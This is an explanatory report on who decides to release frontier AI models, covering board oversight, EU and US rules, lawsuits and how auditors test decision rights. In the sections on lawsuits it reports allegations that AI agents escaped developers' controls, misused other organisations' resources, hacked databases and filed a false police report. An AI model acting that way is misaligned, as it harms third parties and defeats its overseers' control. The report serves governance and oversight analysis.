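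A common objection to giving these people a say in releases is that engineers may need to fix a safeguard within hours, and a committee of busy directors could delay them. This is a good reason to let staff tighten safeguards or withdraw a model without asking, but a weaker reason to let them launch a Critical model that way, because such launches are rare and companies can usually anticipate them. OpenAI knew almost four weeks before it released Astra that the model might be Critical.

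Directors may also lack the technical knowledge to judge the evidence. According to Lopatto, Toner told the court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. A former finance director is unlikely to settle a disagreement between specialists about a result. But some of the most useful questions aren't technical. Anyone on the SSC could have asked which tests of Astra were unfinished and learned that AISI had not completed its monitoring tests.

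The objection about blurred responsibility is harder to answer. If Marlow appoints a chief risk officer, its engineers may treat safety as her job. If the committee must consent to a release, the chief executive can blame the committee for a bad outcome, and members become less willing to criticise a decision they helped make. Marlow can limit these problems by keeping the chief executive accountable for every release and requiring the committee's consent only at the highest risk level. The risk officer could delay a launch and take it to the committee. An outside auditor would then have to review the committee's decisions, since the committee can't judge them impartially.

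A narrow requirement of this kind seems worthwhile, because it would ensure that someone other than the chief executive has seen the evidence and would only occasionally delay a release, by a few days. The risk officer is much less useful if the chief executive can dismiss her without anyone else's approval.

### Pressure from share listings

A long delay to a major model could be very expensive for Anthropic, which needs rapid growth to pay for its computing power. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing it at about $2 trillion. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.

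New shareholders can't easily force a launch, because the founders and the trust control director elections. Anthropic also warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. A shareholder who loses money when Anthropic delays a model will therefore struggle to claim the company misled them.

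The arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders from investors more than it makes the board independent of those leaders. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq's rules would normally restrict to independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The seven founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, but have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

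Listing does make it easier for shareholders to sue directors over how they balanced the different interests. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, shareholders need 2% of the shares to bring such a suit. In a listed one, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83. Investors could sue over too much caution as well as too little.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Less than two weeks later he delayed training of Anthropic's next model, which gives the promise some credibility. But he chose that delay himself, so it does not show what the board would do if he wanted to go faster.

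OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Altman said in September that the company would not list that year, because it had work to do on safety and alignment, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Chief financial officer Sarah Friar had told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027. If it lists then, the SSC may have to judge a model like Astra in the weeks before the share sale, when a delay could lower the price and a serious accident could stop the sale.

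## What does the law require companies to record about who decides?

Most AI safety laws require companies to record how they judge dangerous models, but few require them to record who decided to release one. The European Union comes closest, with a voluntary code under which companies describe how they decided to proceed. California requires large developers to follow the safety rules they publish but lets them choose who applies those rules.

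| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must write about decisions | Who sees it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU; the Code binds only those who sign | Under the Code, who is responsible for risk and how the company decided to proceed | Mainly the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
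| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | How the company reviews safeguards when it decides on a release, and how it governs that process | The public, and a state office for some reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | A published safety framework and incident reports | The public and the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
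| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Reports to a board committee | The committee | None | September 2026 |

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act does not specify who inside the company should approve a release.

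The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Its Safety and Security chapter lists cyberattacks as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

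A signatory must set out who oversees its systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors that work, and who checks that the whole process is adequate. The Code also describes an arrangement that is presumed to be good enough. Under it, Marlow's board committee would oversee the risks, and an executive such as the head of research would manage them. A chief risk officer, who could not also run the business that creates the risks, would monitor how well that executive managed them. The head of internal audit would report on whether the process worked.

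Before going ahead with a model, the signatory must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It must also submit a report on the model, normally by the EU launch, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. The report must explain why the signatory finds the risks acceptable, what would change that judgment, how it decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

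This is more than any American rule requires, but the Code does not expressly require the approver's name or a record of who disagreed. A company could still write that "senior leadership" had weighed the evidence. The AI Office can ask for more information, so it may know who makes up Google's "appropriate governance function" even though the public does not.

The Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, but not simply for departing from the Code. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a full year, a fine of 3% of that year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

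### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

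A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Two of the ten subjects the framework must cover concern decisions. It must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the developer carries out these processes.

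These provisions turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. A company whose framework requires a safety review before release breaks the law if it skips the review. But the company writes the framework, so it can give the final decision to its chief executive, a committee or an unnamed group of leaders. SB 53 does not require board approval, a second signature or a veto for the head of safety.

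A large developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report.

Suppose Marlow publishes such a report for Finch. Readers would learn that staff had tested the model and that an outside company had looked for jailbreaks. Marlow would not have to disclose any disagreement over the decision, including that its safety group had recommended trusted access, that the chief executive had chosen a general release instead, and that the head of security had used her right of delay.

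The law's rule on keeping records is also narrow, covering only text that a company blacks out in a published document. A company may do this to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then explain the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the hidden text for five years. If Marlow blacks out a paragraph about a jailbreak, it has to keep that paragraph until 2031. The rule does not cover an email in which the head of testing objected to the launch.

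### Who else hears about the risks in California

Under SB 53, directors receive some information whether or not the chief executive wants to share it. A large developer must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents anonymously report serious dangers or breaches of the law. It must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The reports may arrive too late to affect a particular release, but a board that had received three similar warnings would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the problem.

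The law exempts the company from having to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, but doesn't forbid the company from sharing it. Meta's plan to send every report to its chief AI officer, including any about him, may therefore be lawful.

These employees can also report problems outside the company. SB 53 bars developers from punishing them for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a breach or a serious danger. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This protection could matter for decision records, since a member of the testing team may be the only person outside senior management who knows someone removed a warning from the file.

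Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. This protects details that could help an attacker, but it also means outsiders cannot compare what a company tells the state about a model with what it publishes.

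### A gap for models that help human hackers

SB 53 is less useful for cyber releases than its general wording suggests. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That incident must involve expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model evading control, or a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

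The definition clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a power company by itself. It is much less clear whether it covers a criminal who uses a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack, even if the damage is the same. A company could assess the risk of such criminal use voluntarily, but it could reasonably argue that SB 53 did not require it to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar gap, while the European code requires signatories to assess the risk that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks.

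Under SB 53, a model is deployed when the company makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to 200 security teams so that they can repair their own software would therefore normally require a transparency report, while giving it to a few outside testers would not. A company could postpone the report by describing its customers as testers, so an auditor would have to check what those users actually did.

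### Why vague rules are safer for the company

California can punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it has set few requirements for how strict the framework must be. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises vague. If Marlow promises that its board committee will approve every release of a model like Finch, one launch without approval is a clear breach, but the same launch may be lawful if Marlow promised only "appropriate senior review".

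A company can also change the promise. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Marlow could drop the requirement for committee approval on Monday, release Finch on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. Having to give reasons would still expose Marlow to criticism. If Marlow claimed in the meantime to be following the old rule, it could also break the law, which bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

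Which rules legally bind a company also depends on which document it has made its legal framework. Anthropic addresses California's requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy would not automatically be a breach of SB 53. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for decision-making, so the state has a stronger argument that the Preparedness Framework's rules are binding too. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the duty to follow published rules.

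The penalties do little to discourage a breach that saves a company several weeks. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The state could find several violations in one release, and a public finding that a company had ignored its safety rules might cost it more than the fine. But if a company expected a delay to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the fine alone would give it no financial reason to comply.

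There is a good argument for letting companies write their own rules, because AI laboratories are organised differently from one another, and a legislature that required a particular committee in 2025 might have chosen the wrong one for the models of 2026. A law could avoid most of that problem by requiring each company to identify its approver and keep a dated record of the decision, while leaving the choice of approver to the company.

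Regulators have already gone further with OpenAI. Delaware's conditions for the company's restructuring preserve a specific committee's power to stop a release. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, says that California's agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The two states could negotiate these terms because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. They have no similar leverage over an ordinary launch by Google or Meta.

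### Audits in Illinois and rules for the auditors

California's SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, but it requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either by requiring annual independent audits starting in 2028.

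An annual audit could reveal problems that a published framework does not. If Marlow's framework requires a safety review before each release, an auditor could ask for the reviews of every model released that year and find that one took place after the launch. But the audit would only test whether Marlow followed its own rule, so Marlow could pass even if its review process were weak.

The late start also puts evidence at risk. An auditor who began work in 2028 would arrive more than a year after the release of GPT-6 Astra. By then, employees may have left and routine deletion may have removed their messages. Audits that cover only the preceding year might never examine the decisions made in 2026.

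The 2025 texts of two California bills covered checks on AI developers. SB 813 provided for state-approved private organisations to verify how developers manage their risks. AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Rules like these matter because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. They would make an audit more trustworthy but would not change who may release a model.

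### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

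The accord has four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team must ensure that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator must assess them. The company must also designate "an independent committee of the board of directors", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee oversees this work, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

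The accord gives directors more information than SB 53 does, because they would hear from the auditor directly. But release does not require the committee's consent. At Marlow, if the auditor told the committee that the monitoring of Finch was unreliable, the committee could insist on a repair, but the chief executive would still have the right to launch. The committee could cite its duty to ensure repairs to demand a delay, although the accord does not expressly give it that power.

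The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the quality of audits could vary. One company could hire a firm for six months and give it access to internal messages, while another could invite an evaluator for a week and show it only test scores. Both could say they had worked with an independent evaluator. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could narrow the difference.

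Little public evidence shows what the signatories have done since. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the fourth layer may have required few changes from them. It could require more from Google and Meta, whose safety frameworks do not give a board committee a role in release decisions. On 1 December, two months after signing, OpenAI's leaders were still proposing shared standards without settling how anyone would enforce them.

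The federal government's next steps have mostly concerned its own organisation. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. According to the accord, its steps may later belong in "laws or regulations". Until then, its main legal effect may come indirectly through ordinary consumer law, under which a company that falsely told customers it had independent audits could face a deception claim.

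### California's case against OpenAI

California is using that kind of law against OpenAI. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

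California is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing amount to a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a direct claim for penalties under SB 53, although a plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful.

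SB 53's definitions may help explain this choice. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The older laws do not require the state to prove a danger on that scale. OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its internal policies would breach SB 53 only if those policies were part of its published framework.

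The main allegations concern testing, not the release of a particular model. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

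If the state proves this, the most important failure happened before anyone had to approve a release. The complaint's introduction attributes the decisions largely to OpenAI as a whole and to an "internal culture" that favours growth. To show that the company acted knowingly, the state will probably need evidence of what particular people knew and approved.

It says OpenAI has so far provided little such evidence. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

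OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour of its models, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has published detailed technical reports as well as independent ones. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot about how its agents behaved while withholding the messages in which managers approved the test.

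The lawsuit may do more to preserve those messages than SB 53 does. A company being sued must keep documents relevant to the case, even if it never published them. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath. That could reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the plans for the test and who had the authority to stop it.

The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, the Associated Press reports. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could instead count each misleading statement, for example, but the ordered changes would probably matter more than the penalties. A judge could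 make OpenAI have a named officer approve dangerous tests, which none of the American statutes requires.

So far the case consists only of allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covered Bonta's comments on the suit the following weekend but mentioned no further step in court.

### Other suits and investigations

OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some support from a private lawsuit dated four days earlier. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. They allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia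 police. The news coverage they cite attributes the false report to an Anthropic model.

Other companies had similar incidents, which weakens the idea that OpenAI's culture alone explains them but does not refute California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests. The nonprofits may find it harder than the state to get a court to examine how these companies make decisions, because they cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, and private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

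Other states have mostly asked for information. Alabama issued a subpoena in August over what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand by 15 states. It says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the attack took place during an internal evaluation, which a rule that applies only to releases would not have covered.

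Florida has gone further in identifying who should answer for a decision. In a suit about ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, which does not concern hacking, the state's Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what the state calls reckless and wilful conduct. To succeed against him, the state will have to connect the alleged harm to his own actions as well as the company's. A similar claim over the release of a model with dangerous cyber capabilities would depend on a record of what the chief executive knew when approving it, and most AI laws do not require companies to make one.

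## How would an auditor test whether decision rights work?

An auditor tests decision rights by comparing a company's rules with what its people did when they released a particular model. An evaluator tests the model itself, for example by giving Finch, an imaginary model made by Marlow, a set of networks to attack and reporting how often it gets in. The auditor finds out who at Marlow read that report, whether the person who approved the release had the authority to do so, and whether they approved it before the launch. These findings don't establish whether Finch is dangerous, because Marlow could follow or break its rules when releasing either a dangerous model or a harmless one.

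Outside assessors have mostly evaluated models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, found that outside assessments up to December 2025 paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. The four organisations that agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI as assessors will do similar work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. ITPro does not mention any of the four checking who approved a release.

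*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. If Marlow's rules let the chief executive release any model after reading a one-page memo, he could follow them perfectly and still know almost nothing about Finch. Most of the audit below concerns compliance, because an auditor can establish it with some certainty.

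### Would the rules work if everyone followed them?

Finch has crossed Marlow's cyber threshold because it finds unknown flaws in well-protected software. The safety group recommended giving it to 200 security teams, but the chief executive approved a general release with the cyber functions blocked. Before examining how Marlow made that decision, the auditor reads the rules to judge their design effectiveness, meaning whether they would achieve their purpose if everyone followed them. The table applies her questions to Marlow's rules and to Appendix B of version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

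| Question | Marlow's rules | OpenAI's Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| What triggers the decision? | A model finds unknown flaws in well-protected software | A planned release that the framework covers |
| Who decides if that person is away? | Not stated | The person designated, though nothing requires a record of the designation |
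| What happens if the decider has a conflict of interest? | He must declare it, but he still decides | Not stated |
| How can someone who disagrees take the matter higher? | The head of security may delay a release by up to 14 days | The board's safety committee can ask for reports, but the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no express right to bring it a disagreement |

Marlow's lack of a deputy is dangerous only if staff treat the chief executive's silence as consent, so the rules should require them to hold a model back when he is unavailable or does not answer. Google's public framework would fail the first question because it does not identify who decides.

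Conflicts of interest are harder to write a rule for. Every AI company's chief executive gains from a successful launch, so barring anyone with a financial interest would leave almost nobody to decide. A narrower rule could work. For example, Marlow could require the board committee's consent if the chief executive's bonus depended on launching Finch by the end of March.

The auditor also finds that no rule sets a deadline for sending evidence to the board committee. This is a design failure even if staff happened to send the evidence early enough for Finch.

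Vague promises are a common obstacle to these tests. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic would comply with this clause whether or not it consulted anyone, so an auditor could not test it. They suggest specifying when consultation is required, and letting reviewers report that they cannot determine compliance when the wording is too vague.

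For other promises, they recommend defining controls, which are specific steps that either happened or did not. At Marlow, the objective might be that the committee can veto a dangerous release before launch. The controls could be that staff send the full test report five working days ahead, that the committee's secretary logs its arrival, and that the servers block outside users until she logs it. An auditor can then test a random selection of controls for each objective. Marlow would have to introduce these controls before the audit, so the first audit might cover little more than their design.

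Homewood and colleagues also describe grading a company's processes by maturity, from improvised to continuously improving. This suits work such as forecasting when models will become dangerous, but it suits release approvals less well because a company with a mature process can still launch its most dangerous model without approval.

### What did people do?

The auditor next tests operating effectiveness, which is whether the right people followed the rules throughout the audit period. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to collect and contain little confidential information, but they would rarely reveal a gap between the rules and daily practice, so she also needs approval emails, staff messages, interviews and computer logs. For each important event, she looks for at least two sources, including one that the person who approved the release could not edit.

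| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Testers finished testing build 41 of Finch and reported that it had crossed the threshold | Signed report, test logs |
| 4 March | The safety group recommended trusted access by five votes to two | Minutes, members' own notes |
| 5 March | The chief executive approved a general release on three conditions | Entry in the approval system |
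| 6 March | A tester found a jailbreak, and the head of security delayed the release | Email, incident ticket |
| 10 March | Engineers fixed the jailbreak, which produced build 42 | Code and build records |
| 11 March | The board committee read the file and did not veto the release | Minutes, record of who opened the file |
| 12 March | Marlow launched build 42 | Server log of the first customer request |

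The dates are in the right order, because the chief executive approved Finch a week before the launch. But he did so before anyone had found the jailbreak, so the auditor asks whether he learned of it and confirmed his decision. If he didn't, his approval was based on evidence that was out of date by the launch.

She also compares the digital fingerprints of the build that staff tested and the build that customers received. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a build's files, and it changes if the files change. The two do not match, because Marlow tested build 41 and shipped build 42. Testers had confirmed that the jailbreak no longer worked on build 42 but had not repeated the other tests. Fixing one jailbreak can weaken another safeguard, so the auditor checks whether Marlow's rules allow partial retesting and who agreed to it.

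The auditor also needs dated copies of the system's settings from the tests and from launch day, because matching fingerprints show only that the model itself is the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "configuration drift", in which an unchanged model becomes riskier because staff have relaxed a filter, connected a new tool or changed the point at which monitors raise an alarm.

The auditor checks which files the chief executive opened to find out what evidence he had. He read the two-page summary but not the 60-page report. That may be enough under Marlow's rules, but the log can't show how well he understood the summary. So she interviews him and asks what the testers didn't have time to test. If he can't answer, he may have lacked information he needed for the decision, even though he had the right to make it.

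The safety group's five-to-two vote shows that members felt able to disagree, but the minutes should also explain why two objected, since they might have wanted a wider release or no release at all. OpenAI's promise to document its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning does not expressly cover members' dissent or the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the group's advice, so an auditor at OpenAI would have to ask for both.

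Finally, the auditor checks the three conditions attached to the approval. Engineers had to fix any jailbreak that testers found before launch, an engineer had to be on duty every night, and staff had to review reports of misuse seven days after launch. Someone has marked all three as met. The retest log confirms the fix, and the staff rota and account permissions show that the engineer on duty could switch Finch off. Marlow failed to meet only the third condition. Staff reviewed the misuse reports after 16 days, a few days before someone used Finch to attack a water company.

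### Four failures that tidy paperwork can hide

The auditor could reconstruct these events because Marlow kept honest records. If small details of the story were different, the file would look just as orderly but conceal a serious failure.

Suppose the chief executive signed the approval form on 16 March, four days after the launch, but the form is dated 5 March. An auditor can detect this by comparing the date on the form with the time the document system saved it and the server log of the first customer request. The chief executive may still have approved Finch on a call before the launch and forgotten the paperwork, in which case somebody probably mentioned the call in a message that day. If the auditor finds no such message, staff may have launched first and asked for approval afterwards.

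A company can also change the threshold. Suppose Finch found unknown flaws in four of ten attempts, and during the review a manager changed "finds unknown flaws" to "reliably finds unknown flaws" in the threshold. Finch no longer crosses it, and every document in the final file uses the new wording. The auditor retrieves the version in force when testing began and applies both versions to Finch's results. If the outcomes differ, she asks who proposed the edit, whether that person had seen the results, and who approved it. Marlow may have had a good reason to clarify the wording, but it could have waited to apply the new version to its next model.

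An auditor would have to judge a release by the policy version in force at the time, which might not be the one staff show her. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under version 3.3 of its policy, then replaced that version about a month later.

The evidence given to the board can also be misleading. Suppose the safety group wrote, "Do not offer Finch to the public until we have tested build 42," and the chief executive's office shortened this to "The group suggests further testing" when preparing the committee's file. The minutes would correctly show that the committee read a recommendation, but not that its wording had changed. To catch the change, the auditor gets the agreed text from members of the safety group rather than from the office that prepared the file. She compares the two versions and asks the directors whether the original would have changed their decision.

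An unrecorded exception is the hardest of these failures to find from the paperwork. Suppose a large customer wanted Finch without the blocks and the chief executive agreed by telephone. Every approval in Marlow's records would still be in order, because this one was never recorded. The auditor therefore has to start from the servers, listing every account that can use the blocked functions and looking for an approval for each. If 13 accounts have access and Marlow has approvals for 12, someone must explain why the other account has access.

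The same method would help with releases that never reached a reviewer, such as Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India. An auditor who checked only models the joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed would have missed that test. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a related mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and overlooks partner previews, customised versions and internal tools. A complete list of running models, taken from the company's computing records, is a better starting point than a list of announced launches.

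### How many releases must an auditor examine?

Auditors of ordinary companies often examine a random sample because they can't read every invoice. If 10% of a company's releases break its rules, the chance that 29 releases chosen at random all follow them is 0.9^29, or about 0.047. An auditor who finds no violations in such a sample can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of releases break the rules. With 28 releases, the chance is 0.052, slightly above the usual 5% limit.

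| Releases examined, with no failures | Failure rate the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 12 | Above 22% |
| 29 | Above 10% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

No AI company has released 29 models with dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic launched Mythos-class models four times between April and November 2026. Even if all four launches had followed the rules, an auditor could not rule out that the process fails about half the time.

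The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure she examines. If backdated forms and missing records hid half of them, a true failure rate of 10% would look like 5%, and she would need 59 clean releases instead of 29. Even if she recognised every failure, finding one would mean she needed a sample of 46 releases, rather than 29, to claim that fewer than 10% fail.

The auditor should examine every release, since there are so few. Suppose Marlow made 12 releases in a year and broke its rules in two. If the auditor picked six at random, she would miss both failures about 23% of the time. Examining all 12 removes this sampling error, so she can report the number of failures she found rather than an estimate. She still can't promise much about whether Marlow will follow its rules in the future, especially if it has since changed those rules or its chief executive.

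Sampling remains useful for smaller decisions that a company makes often. If Marlow had vetted 200 security teams for trusted access, the auditor could pick 29 at random and check whether staff had confirmed each team's identity. She could also sample jailbreak reports or requests to switch off a filter. These checks would show whether staff routinely follow rules, but not whether the chief executive follows them when a major launch is at stake.

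### Interviews and rehearsals

Interviews can partly make up for the small number of cases. The auditor might separately ask the head of testing, the head of security, a director, a product manager and the engineer on duty who could have stopped Finch on 11 March. If they give three different answers, Marlow's written rules are not the ones its staff would use under pressure.

Homewood and colleagues point out that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or own shares that would lose value. Confidentiality agreements can make them unsure what they may disclose. Private interviews and a clear explanation of what those agreements allow both help.

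OpenAI's arrangement with its new assessors would make this kind of interview difficult. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An assessor may still be able to study a model's behaviour within these limits, but an auditor would have trouble finding out whether a recommendation had been softened.

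A rehearsal can test a right that nobody has used. Marlow's engineer on duty has already switched Finch off during a real attack, which is good evidence that this right works, but the committee has never vetoed a release. To test the veto, the auditor could arrange with the committee's chair for staff to receive a realistic but false test result the day before a launch. The rehearsal would use a copy of the service that no customer depends on. The auditor would measure how long the result took to reach someone who could stop the launch, and check whether the servers carried out that person's command.

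In 2025, OpenAI decided to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards by people trying to defeat them, according to the change log in version 2 of its framework. This testing shows whether an attacker can get past a filter, but not whether an employee can get a launch cancelled at short notice. OpenAI has since set targets that a drill could measure, such as 30 minutes for its monitoring system to raise an alert.

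People may behave better in a drill than in a real dispute. A chief executive who suspects that the launch is not real has no reason to resist a veto. A drill therefore gives better evidence about missing permissions, unanswered telephones and absent deputies than about whether anyone would have the courage to veto a real launch.

### Who should carry out the audit?

Many large companies divide this work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. At Marlow, the researchers and product managers who build and launch Finch are the first line, and they are responsible for managing the risks of their own work. The safety group and the head of security are the second line, because they advise on those risks and challenge the people taking them. Internal audit is the third line, and it reports to the board on whether the first two are doing their jobs.

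The division matters because people are poor judges of decisions they took part in. OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for both recommending releases under the framework and overseeing adherence to it. The group can reasonably watch for breaches day to day, but it would not be a credible auditor of a release it had recommended.

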